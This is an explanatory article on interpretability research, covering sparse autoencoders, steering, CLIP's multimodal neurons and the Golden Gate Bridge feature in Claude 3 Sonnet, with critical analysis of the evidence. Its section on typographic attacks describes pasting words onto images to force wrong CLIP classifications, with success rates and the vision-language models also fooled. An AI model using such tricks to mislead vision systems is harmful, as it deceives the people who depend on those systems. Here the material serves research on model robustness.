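# Features that respond to one concept across languages and images: the Golden Gate Bridge feature and other cases

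## What a feature is and how it is tested

A feature is a direction in a neural network's internal activations that represents one property of the input, such as that a passage is about brain science or that a line of code contains an error. Some features respond to the same concept in several languages, and some respond to it in both text and images. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported the best-known example, a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. This research is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models compute their outputs. It can help show whether a multilingual model has one internal representation of a bridge or a separate one for each language.

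### From text to vectors

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors all have the same length, and they then pass through a stack of layers. *Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) examines Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google that has 34 layers and vectors of length 2,560.

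Each layer does two jobs. Its attention module moves information between token positions, so that the vector at "Bridge" can pick up the fact that "Golden Gate" came just before. Its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither of them overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to the vector that came in:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + MLP output

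Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, follow this sum back to the start: at any layer, the vector equals the original token vector plus everything that the attention modules and MLPs have added so far. This running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. (Researchers can also apply that conversion early, at a middle layer, to see which word the vector is closest to, a trick that goes by the name of the logit lens.)

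The numbers that the model computes along the way are its activations. They are easy to record and, on their face, mean nothing.

### Neurons and superposition

The obvious place to look for a concept is a single neuron, one of the units inside an MLP. In the ideal case that Barez and colleagues describe, a neuron has a high activation at the word "blue" and an activation near zero elsewhere, and raising its activation shifts the output towards blue things. Such neurons exist, but they seem to be rare in large language models. Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

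Templeton and colleagues read through the activations of 50 random neurons and 50 random features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons were much harder to interpret and were typically active in several unrelated contexts. For 82% of the sampled features, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so most features did not closely match a single neuron in those layers.

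Two hypotheses offer an explanation for why a single neuron responds to a jumble of things. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its activations. Adding the direction to a vector pushes the output towards the concept, and projecting a vector onto the direction measures how strongly the concept is present. The superposition hypothesis adds that a model has many more such directions than dimensions. A space of 2,560 dimensions has room for only 2,560 directions at right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A neuron is one axis of its layer's space, and many of these directions have a component along that axis, so the neuron responds to many different concepts.

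Packing directions this way introduces errors. Suppose two directions of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1, where a right angle would give 0. When the first concept is present at strength 5, the reading along the second direction is 0.5, even though the second concept is absent. One error of that size does little harm, but errors from many concepts at once would add up. Sparsity prevents this, because any given token involves only a few of the concepts that the model can represent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need directions that overlap less with others.

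In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to fit five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When features are sparse, toy networks like this one store additional features in superposition.

Whether large language models work this way remains open. Barez and colleagues list representations that do not look linear, and they cite a result that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. They add that the standard extraction methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition, so their success does not prove the theory that inspired them.

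### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, we can try to learn that set with a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The set it learns is called its dictionary. The SAE's encoder turns an activation vector into a list of feature strengths, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the vector from that list.

Let x be the residual-stream vector at one token. For each feature i, the encoder computes a strength:

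fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a learned vector that detects the feature and aᵢ is a learned offset. ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so a feature is either off or on at some positive strength. The decoder then adds the features up:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

The symbol x̂ stands for the reconstruction, b for a learned constant vector, n for the number of features in the dictionary, and dᵢ for the direction of feature i, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts all the learned quantities to make the following loss small, averaged over a great many tokens:

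loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The rest is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all feature strengths times λ, a number that the researchers choose. Suppose λ is 0.01. Using one more feature at strength 1 then raises the penalty by 0.01, so it lowers the loss only if it cuts the reconstruction error by more than 0.01. Under that pressure most features stay at zero for most tokens. (Templeton and colleagues let the decoder vectors take any length and multiply each strength by the length of its vector, which comes to the same thing. Otherwise training could cut the penalty for free, with tiny strengths and very long vectors.)

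"Scaling Monosemanticity" describes three SAEs trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

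Training gives each feature an index number but no name. A person or, these days, often another language model then reads the passages on which the feature is most active and proposes a description as a hypothesis.

Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs with the same design and training data but different random starting points often share fewer than half their features, though the frequent and semantically clear ones tend to recur. They also describe absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate in some cases because a narrower one has taken over part of its direction. For example, a feature for words starting with S fails to activate on "short" because a feature for that word activates instead. The same could plausibly happen across languages. A concept's feature might fail to activate on the Japanese word for it because a feature for that word has absorbed it, and the SAE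 would then make the model seem to share less between languages than it does.

Later designs change how the encoder enforces sparsity. Top-k SAEs keep only the k largest strengths, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each feature. The penalty above makes strengths too low, and both designs avoid this problem. The cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE, approximates the computation of the MLPs so that researchers can trace links between features.

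### Specificity and sensitivity

Testing a proposed description of a feature involves three questions. Is the concept reliably present when the feature is active (specificity)? Is the feature reliably active when the concept is present (sensitivity)? Does the feature influence the model's output?

A feature's specificity and sensitivity can differ widely. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and a feature is active on 50 passages, 48 of which mention the bridge. Its specificity, which statisticians call precision, is 48/50, or 0.96. Its sensitivity, which they call recall, is 48/100, or 0.48. Most feature descriptions come from reading the activating passages. Someone who read only those 50 passages would think the feature nearly perfect, because they wouldn't see the 52 bridge passages it missed.

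To measure specificity, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, score roughly a thousand activations of a feature from 0 (the description is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). They tested four features this way, all picked for being easy to interpret, and found that strong activations scored high and weak ones scored lower. Sensitivity was harder to measure, because it is difficult to choose text about a concept without bias.

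Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested how reliably features respond to text similar to their known examples. For each feature, they took 15 passages that activated it, had a language model write 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the feature. They used a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Among 1,347 features with near-perfect interpretability scores, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Human judges confirmed that the problem was with the features. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of real examples.

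Eighty-two out of 1,347 is about 6%, but the share among all the features sampled is probably higher. Tian and colleagues had already discarded nearly four fifths of them, the rare ones and those that failed on shortened versions of their own examples, so the ones they kept were probably simpler and more reliable. They also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow.

A claim that a feature is multilingual is mostly a claim about sensitivity, because the feature has to be active when the concept appears in Japanese as well as in English. Generating more passages like the English examples will not test this. Specificity also matters, since a feature active on every Japanese sentence would also be active on Japanese sentences about bridges.

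### Changing activations to test influence

Neither measure shows that the feature affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that a feature could respond to something consistently and have no function. Researchers test for an effect by steering, which means changing the feature's activation while the model runs and looking at the output. Clamping is a form of steering that fixes the activation at a chosen value, and ablation sets it to zero.

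In *Scaling Monosemanticity* clamping works as follows. The real vector x equals the SAE's reconstruction plus a leftover error. The researchers replace one feature's strength in the reconstruction with the value they want, leave every other strength and the leftover error alone, and put the sum back into the residual stream. Everything that they left alone cancels out of the difference, and what remains is short:

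x′ = x + (c − f)d

Here f is the feature's current activation, c is the clamped value, d is the feature's direction (of length 1), and x′ is the vector that the later layers take as input.

For an example in two dimensions instead of thousands, let x = (2, 1), d = (0.6, 0.8) and f = 2. Clamping the feature to c = 10 adds 8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 6.4), so x′ = (6.8, 7.4). Ablation sets c = 0 and subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), so x′ = (0.8, −0.6). The clamped value c can also be negative, although the encoder never produces a negative value.

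Templeton and colleagues made this change at every token position and stated c as a multiple of the highest activation they had seen in their data. They usually had to go outside the natural range to get interesting results, and they suspected this was because related features normally rise together, while they were changing only one. Steering therefore shows what a feature can do to the output at activations beyond those ordinary text produces. Ablation is closer to testing the feature's ordinary role, but it can make a feature the model uses look unused, because the output may hardly change if a second feature carries the same information.

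Barez and colleagues ask for evidence both that removing the feature removes the concept from the response (necessity) and that activating it alone produces the behaviour (sufficiency). Confusingly, they use "specificity" for a third requirement, that the effect of the intervention matches the concept and does not involve other concepts.

Activation patching does not require a dictionary. Researchers run the model on one input, save some of its activations, and write them over the corresponding activations in a run on another input. For example, suppose the first input is "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" and the second is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If copying one vector from the first run into the second changes the answer from Paris to San Francisco, that vector carried enough information to determine the city. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim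 and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of copying. Copying activations from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it identifies which are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying in the other direction identifies which are necessary for it.

A patch replaces the whole vector, so the result alone does not show which part of it caused the change. Qian and Scherrer used controls to address this. They collected four-way multiple-choice questions that Gemma 3 4B answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another, then copied the vector at the last token from the successful run into the failing one. Accuracy was 0.22 when they patched at layer 16 and 0.71 at layer 17. When they copied the vector from a successful run on a different question, accuracy levelled off at 0.26, about what guessing would achieve. So by layer 17 the vector held information specific to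 the question, not just a general push towards answering well.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda found that activation patching could lead to different conclusions about the same model, depending on how the input was corrupted and how the output was measured. They also found tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model into states unlike any it normally enters.

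### Comparing a text with its translation

Testing features one at a time says little about how much two languages have in common overall. For that, researchers list the features active on a text and the features active on its translation, and compute the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = features active on both ÷ features active on at least one

If 40 features are active on an English text, 50 on its French translation, and 30 on both, then 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 are active on at least one, and the IoU is 30/60 = 0.5. If an unrelated text also activates 50 features but shares only 10 with the English text, then 80 are active on at least one, and the IoU is 10/80 = 0.125.

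An IoU of 0.5 means little without the score of an unrelated pair for comparison, because even unrelated texts may share features for punctuation or for prose in general. The highest possible IoU is also below 1 when the two texts have different numbers of active features. With 40 and 50 active features, it is 40/50 = 0.8. IoU also ignores how strongly each feature is active and doesn't measure how any feature affects the output.

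### Response and influence across languages

A direction that responds to a concept across languages or modalities does not necessarily influence outputs across them, and the term "feature" can hide this difference. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a structure whose activation both predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, which excludes a direction that only responds. Researchers who work with SAEs commonly call any dictionary entry a feature, whether or not anybody has intervened on it, so "a multilingual feature" may only mean an entry that is active on translations.

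In practice, one property can occur without the other. Qian and Scherrer looked for the signals that determine which language Gemma writes in. Sparse features at the last token of the prompt clearly distinguished closely related languages, but intervening at that token did not change the model's output language. In another case, a single direction in the residual stream was enough to switch the output language, but no set of SAE features reproduced the switch. They intervened at only one token position, so the model may well use the first signal elsewhere. Tests on an SAE's features also miss the part of the activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct, which may be why the second signal did not show up in the features.

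Evidence that a feature influences what a model writes in one language also doesn't show that it does so in another. Suppose a feature is active on Japanese text about a bridge, and clamping it makes the model write about the bridge in English. The feature may still have no effect on what the model writes in Japanese, because other features could be responsible for that output. Testing this requires changing the feature while the model is working in Japanese or, for a feature that responds to photographs, while the model is describing one.

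## Neurons in CLIP that respond to pictures and written names

The idea that a single unit could respond to both a person's face and their written name comes from neuroscience. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) studied eight patients with drug-resistant epilepsy. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and fine wires on those electrodes recorded the activity of neurons in the medial temporal lobe, a region that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory.

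Each patient first looked at about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures set off a response, and in a later session they showed three to eight different views of each of those subjects, showing each view six times for one second. They recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were small groups of neurons that they could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, building, animal or object.

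One neuron responded to all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and hardly at all to the other 80 pictures. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, the letters "Halle Berry", and Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not to someone else in the costume. One patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a group of neurons in that patient responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". But only eight of the 132 units responded to both a subject and its written name.

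Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that the brain has one neuron per person. Some units responded to two people, and the researchers had found pictures that triggered responses within short sessions. If each neuron responded to only one of the thousands of things a patient knows, a set of 94 pictures would almost never have included that thing. The Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*, according to the review *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. Feucht and Bau (2024) mention in their course notes, *Neuron Interpretation*, that Gabriel Kreiman, one of the original team, has come to doubt this line of work.

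The 2005 results concern only vision, because the names were shown on a screen. The same group later also played recordings of names. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes their account of a neuron that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey, to her written name and to her spoken name, and more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

### How CLIP learns from captions

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) described units that looked very similar in CLIP, an artificial network that OpenAI had announced two months earlier. CLIP consists of two separate networks, an image encoder that turns a picture into a vector and a text encoder that turns a caption into a vector of the same length.

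The training data are 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes the procedure. Training takes a batch of N pairs and compares every picture with every caption, using the cosine similarity of their vectors u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true image-text pairs in a batch and lower that of the N² − N false ones. With four true pairs there are 16 comparisons, four to raise and twelve to lower.

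A photograph of an actor in a Spider-Man costume and a page from a comic will often both have captions that mention Spider-Man, so the image encoder does better if it gives the two pictures similar vectors. It can therefore learn to group them without a label identifying Spider-Man. Captions also often repeat words visible in the picture, which plausibly explains why CLIP learned to read.

CLIP can sort pictures into categories it wasn't trained on, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes each category as a caption, such as "a photo of an apple", and CLIP picks the caption whose vector is closest to the picture's.

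### Finding out what a neuron responds to

Goh and colleagues focused on the image encoder of a mid-sized CLIP model. This encoder is a convolutional network, in which each neuron is a filter applied at every position in the picture. They looked mainly at the last convolutional layer, just before the encoder condenses the picture into one vector.

One of the researchers' methods was to collect dataset examples, the pictures from a large collection that activate a neuron most. Another was feature visualisation, which creates a picture from scratch. It starts from an arbitrary image, computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. The result is a picture close to the strongest input for that neuron.

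Dataset examples and feature visualisation both have trouble with a neuron that responds to several kinds of picture. The top examples may all be of one kind, and the visualisation may show only one kind or blend several into nonsense. So the researchers added a term to feature visualisation that pulled the picture towards a chosen theme, such as faces, logos or text, and made one visualisation per theme. They also made images of written English words and checked which ones activated each neuron.

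### The Spider-Man neuron

The best-known case is neuron 244, which Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found by looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comics and drawings of the character, and to an image of the word "spider". By comparison, a neuron in an older image classifier, Inception v1, responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawn faces or to text.

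The "Spider-Man neuron" also responds to photographs of ordinary spiders, spider-themed icons, and other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, so its name makes it sound slightly more specific than it is. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, which cover a subject and the things associated with it, and warn that the term "concept neuron" may encourage people to overinterpret them.

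"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" gives no figure for how selectively the Spider-Man neuron responds to Spider-Man, but it does estimate how many neurons in the layer are interpretable. In a sample of 50 neurons, 76% were judged interpretable, with a 95% confidence interval from 64% to 88%. Another 18% were polysemantic but had interpretable parts, and the remaining 6% were judged uninterpretable. Some of the polysemantic neurons combined superficially linked concepts, such as one that responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

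"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" looks most closely at a neuron for Donald Trump, the only person for whom the researchers found a neuron in every CLIP model they examined. They collected about 650 pictures that activated it to different degrees and sorted them by hand without seeing the activations. More than 90% of the pictures with activations above 30 standard deviations related to Trump. Photographs of Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with him, activated the neuron more weakly.

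That measures specificity at high activations, and *Multimodal Neurons* notes in its appendix that plots of this kind do not show how many relevant pictures a neuron misses. A neuron can also respond to different things at different activation levels. A neuron for East Africa was most active on flags, country names and other national symbols, but its medium activations, which are far more common, mostly tracked the ethnicity of the people in the picture.

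### Written words as pictures

When Goh and colleagues write that a neuron responds to text, they mean text inside an image. The image encoder receives the word "spider" as pixels, just as it receives the costume. Text that a user types goes into a separate text encoder, so it never activates neuron 244, which is in the image encoder.

CLIP processes text and images in separate encoders and compares only their final vectors. Typing "spider" may well produce a vector close to that of a spider photograph, but Goh and colleagues found this less interesting because CLIP is trained to produce such matches. They suggest that the match between the encoders might be the analogue of a human neuron responding to a spoken name. Inside the image encoder, they found a unit that responds to the same concept in photographs, drawings and lettering. For a single feature to respond to both typed text and images,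 a model would need to process both through the same layers.

The neurons also responded across languages to a limited extent, even though OpenAI had filtered the training data to English. A "positivity" neuron responded to images of the words "Thank You", "Merci", "Danke", "Gracias" and the Indonesian "Selamat". Arabic, Chinese and Japanese scripts activated neurons for the corresponding regions, but the researchers found no case in which a word in a non-Latin script activated a neuron for its meaning.

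### Typographic attacks

If the same neuron responds to a thing and to its written name, writing the name on something else might fool the model. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, proposed trying this after the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images. They taped a piece of paper with "iPod" written on it to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Gizmodo reported that CLIP was more confident in this wrong answer than in the right one. Goh and colleagues named such tricks typographic attacks.

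Because a single apple is weak evidence, "Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also reports an automated test on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Each photograph had a word pasted onto it in the same eight places. An attack succeeded if the classifier's top answer changed to the target class. Before any attack, the classifier was right on 74.2% of the pictures.

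| Text pasted onto the picture | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| "trash" | waste container | 95.4% |
| "shark" | great white shark | 62.2% |
| "meow" | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The most successful attacks had a 97% success rate while changing only about 7% of the pixels. Some attacks, such as the piggy bank one, were weak, and the researchers had searched for words that worked, so these rates don't apply to words in general.

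The attacks prove that writing in a picture can determine CLIP's answer. They are weaker evidence about any particular neuron, because changing the input can alter every activation in the network. OpenAI's announcement describes the dollar-sign attack as forcing the "finance neuron" to fire, but the researchers did this only by changing the picture. They had seen that the neuron responded to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and correctly predicted that dollar signs would make the classifier answer "piggy bank". That prediction is some evidence that the neuron affects the answer. They found other attacks, including "pizza" and "iPod", by trying short class names until some worked, without using what they knew about any neuron.

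A stricter test would be to paste dollar signs onto a photograph of a dog, hold the finance neuron at its value for the original photograph, and check whether the answer returned to "dog". The article does not report this experiment. A wrong answer also does not show that CLIP fails to represent the apple, because the classifier can give only one label to a picture that contains both an apple and the word "iPod".

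### Changing activations inside CLIP

*Multimodal Neurons* does contain one direct intervention, in a footnote about emotions. Goh and colleagues wanted to know which image neurons contribute to the match with a typed sentence such as "I feel bored". They approximated CLIP's matching score as

score = xᵀWy / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

where x holds the activations of the image neurons, y is the vector for the sentence, and W is a matrix that they derived from CLIP's weights. For a given sentence, Wy gives one weight per image neuron. The largest weights for "bored" belonged to neurons for relaxed and grumpy expressions, and "surprise" came out as celebration plus shock.

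Because the formula is only approximate, the researchers checked it by giving CLIP a blank image and artificially raising the activation of the top neuron for an emotion. The score of the corresponding emotion word went up. This is steering, and it shows that a neuron in the image encoder can affect how well a picture matches typed text. The test is modest, though, because the neurons sit at the very end of the image encoder, with little computation left before the score, and the footnote does not say how large the effects were. The researchers do not report removing a neuron to test whether it was necessary, and the check did not involve the Spider-Man neuron.

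In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP models whose image encoder is a transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and collects information from them in one extra token. They pasted text onto pictures and looked for attention heads, the separate units of an attention module, that concentrated on the area with the text. They then stopped those heads, at most about a tenth of the total, from writing to the extra token. Accuracy on pictures with misleading labels rose by up to 22.06%, while accuracy on ordinary pictures from the same set fell by less than 1%. The errors caused by misleading labels therefore depend on identifiable parts of the network, though these parts are attention heads and not the neurons studied in 2021 in a different CLIP model.

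Language models that take images also have this weakness. *SCAM* (2025) tested many models on photographs of objects with misleading words on sticky notes, and accuracy dropped significantly. LLaVA models inherited the problem from their vision encoders, although a larger language model could reduce it.

### Why researchers moved on from single neurons

The 2021 work already gave reasons not to look for one neuron per concept. CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of neurons, not a dedicated one. Which people and regions get their own neuron seems to be partly chance and varies between models. Every model had an Australia neuron, for example, but only some had one for the UK.

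The clearest failure was San Francisco, for which the researchers never found a neuron, even though CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from the city and sometimes even from which neighbourhood. The concept did not seem to break down into neurons for "California" and "city" either. OpenAI suggested in its announcement that the information might lie in a direction in the activations, or in some more complicated shape.

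The emotion results also suggested studying directions rather than single neurons, since a weighted combination of neurons is a direction. Individual neurons were unusually easy to interpret in CLIP. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found neurons much harder to interpret than the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, which need not align with any single neuron. Researchers have since trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP too.

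## What activates the Golden Gate Bridge feature

Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas Goh and colleagues never found a neuron for San Francisco in CLIP. Templeton and colleagues described the feature in May 2024, along with many others from the same model. Sonnet was Anthropic's medium-sized model at the time, and the researchers studied the version that customers were using.

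"Scaling Monosemanticity" uses the model's middle layer for its three dictionaries because abstract features were expected there. The share of dead, or unused, features rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary still has about 12 million working features out of 34 million. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is one of them, and its label, 34M/31164353, gives the dictionary's size followed by the feature's index number.

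### Finding one feature among millions

Nobody can read through 12 million features. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched by giving Sonnet a short prompt about a concept and listing the features with the highest activations on one of its tokens. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five were:

1. the Golden Gate Bridge feature
2. a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages, including Russian
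3. a feature for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
4. a feature for the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, also in several languages (one example is the German "Königin-Luise-Brücke")
5. a feature for the names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

Even this short phrase activates several overlapping features, at least three of which relate to bridges. To show that 34M/31164353 represents the Golden Gate Bridge in particular, a test has to distinguish it from features for bridges or landmarks in general.

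### Specificity in text

Templeton and colleagues print five of the passages on which the feature is most active. One is about a park next to the bridge, and another compares a different bridge to it because of its colour. All five contain the English words "Golden Gate Bridge", so these passages alone are consistent with a feature that detects only that English phrase.

Claude 3 Opus rated many more passages, and the researchers checked some of its ratings by hand. The strongest activations all matched the description closely, while weaker ones also occurred on other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges, tourist attractions and monuments.

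"Scaling Monosemanticity" suggests several reasons why a feature might become less specific as its activation weakens, but doesn't settle on one. Activation strength might represent how confident the model is that the bridge is relevant, or how central the bridge is to the passage. The autoencoder might have separated the feature imperfectly from others, or other features might interfere because their directions are not quite at right angles to it. The description of the feature might also be slightly wrong in a way that only shows when the activation is weak.

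Weak activations can still be distantly related to the concept. A feature for transport infrastructure in the smallest dictionary activates strongly on trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. One of its weak activations is on repair instructions that explain which through-holes to use for particular parts.

These ratings are probably better than average because the researchers picked easy features for this test. But randomly chosen features were also significantly more specific than neurons in the previous layer.

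### Six sentences from Wikipedia

Templeton and colleagues tested the feature on the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek. They removed any English in brackets so that the English name could not activate the feature. The feature was strongly active on all six sentences, and in each one it had the highest average activation of any feature.

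The ranking puts the Golden Gate Bridge feature above competing features. On the Russian sentence, for example, it had a higher average activation than the feature for the word "bridge", which also responds to Russian.

A possible objection is that many languages borrow foreign names by spelling out their sound. If all six did that here, the feature might only have learned several spellings of "Golden Gate". But the sentences themselves show that this explains at most half of the result:

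| Language | Name at the start of the sentence | How it relates to the English name |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 金門大橋 | translation |
| Japanese | ゴールデン・ゲート・ブリッジ | English sounds, with a translated name after it |
| Korean | 골든게이트 교 | English sounds plus a Korean word for bridge |
| Russian | мост золотые ворота | translation |
| Vietnamese | Cầu Cổng Vàng | translation |
| Greek | γεφυρα γκολντεν γκειτ | English sounds plus the Greek word for bridge |

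A feature that responded only to the sound of the English name could activate on the Japanese, Korean and Greek sentences. It would not activate on the other three, which use words that mean "golden" and "gate" but sound nothing like the English words.

At least four of the sentences also mention San Francisco or California, so a feature for sights around San Francisco might have been active on all of them. The English ratings make this less likely, because the strongest activations there were on the bridge itself. A direct test would check whether the feature is much less active on sentences about Alcatraz or another local bridge in the same six languages. Templeton and colleagues do not report such a comparison, so the evidence that the feature is specific to the bridge comes mainly from English.

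Six sentences are also a small sample. A feature that responded to only 70% of such sentences would still respond to all six about 12% of the time (0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12). The first sentence of an encyclopedia article is also about the easiest test, since it names its subject and says what it is. A passing reference in a Korean novel would be a harder one.

Templeton and colleagues present the six sentences as a basic check, not a rigorous measurement of sensitivity. They point out that a feature may represent something narrower than its description. It will then fail to activate on some text that fits the description, even though it activates reliably on the narrower thing.

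*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposes a simple test for English, which is to search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and plot the feature's activation at each occurrence. If the feature often failed to activate on the phrase, that would be an important limitation. The same search would work for 金門大橋 or any other name in the table, and would cover far more than one sentence per language.

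Later results from other models give some reason to expect the feature to miss some relevant inputs. In the Gemma 2 2B dictionaries that Tian and colleagues tested, average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million. Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew in all seven autoencoder designs they compared, and it was consistently low in the plain ReLU design, the kind used on Sonnet. Sonnet's largest dictionary is over 30 times the size of their largest. These results don't measure the bridge feature's sensitivity, but they do make six successes a poor basis for assuming that it rarely misses.

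### Photographs of the bridge

Sonnet accepts images as well as text, and both produce activations in its residual stream. Templeton and colleagues trained the dictionaries on text alone, but the bridge feature is also active on pictures of the bridge.

Some features are strongly active on almost any image, so to find the ones relevant to a picture of the bridge, the researchers discarded every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Of the features that remained, the bridge feature had the highest activation on the picture of the bridge. The next two respond to descriptions of places in San Francisco and to San Francisco phone numbers, and the one after that responds to descriptions of landmarks and nature trails.

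The bridge feature responds to both typed text and photographs, whereas the Spider-Man neuron responded to the word "spider" only as part of an image. The result is more convincing because the autoencoder was trained only on text. If it had also seen images, it might have learned to combine two separate directions, one for sentences about the bridge and one for pictures of it. Since a direction learned from text alone also picks out photographs of the bridge, Sonnet itself must represent the text and the photographs in a similar way.

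It is unknown how reliably the feature responds to pictures, because the researchers selected their images by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, rather than at random. Taylor Swift is also an easy comparison, since a portrait has almost nothing in common with a photograph of a bridge. A picture of another red suspension bridge would show whether the feature responds specifically to the Golden Gate Bridge. It would also help to check the photographs for signs, because a model that can read might respond to the bridge's name rather than its shape.

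Some of the other matches between text and images are much looser. A feature for backdoors in computer code, which are hidden ways into a program, is also active on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. A feature for insecure code is active on images of people getting past security measures. In these examples, code and photographs share an abstract idea, but it is much easier to be generous when judging whether a picture fits an idea as broad as "hidden access" than when judging whether it shows a particular bridge.

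### Most of the activations are weak

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* accepts that the feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations but objects to naming the feature on that basis, which it compares to calling water "the drowning liquid". It estimates by eye from Anthropic's graph that these very high activations make up less than 10% of all the feature's activations. Claude 3 Opus rated the bridge as irrelevant to the median passage where the feature is active.

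The complaint is partly about how the examples are displayed. Anthropic's feature browser divides the range from zero to the maximum activation into equal intervals and shows samples from each, so readers see about as many of the rare, strong activations as of the very common weak ones. The post suggests labeling each interval with the fraction of activations it contains.

How much this matters depends on what the feature is used for. The problem hardly affects someone who clamps a feature to ten times its maximum, because that is far above the weak range. But an alarm that goes off whenever a "code error" feature is active would give constant false alarms. Ignoring activations below some threshold would reduce these, but it would also miss some real errors, and more of them as the threshold rises.

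Templeton and colleagues argue that a feature's specificity matters most at its largest activations, because these have the most effect on the model's behaviour. They do not expect very weak activations to be especially meaningful. They also saw that rounding small activations down to zero could improve specificity without making the autoencoder's reconstruction much worse.

A commenter on the post makes a similar point and suggests weighting each activation by its strength. Suppose, for example, that a feature has ten activations of strength 10 on the bridge and 90 activations of strength 0.5 on other things. The bridge accounts for 10% of the activations by count, but 100 / (100 + 45), or about 69%, by total strength.

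The same commenter concedes that weak activations matter too, because removing them also worsens the model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does. If later layers use those weak activations for something else, then "Golden Gate Bridge" is an incomplete description of the feature. The objection to the name therefore seems right, though the reply also seems right about why the name is still useful.

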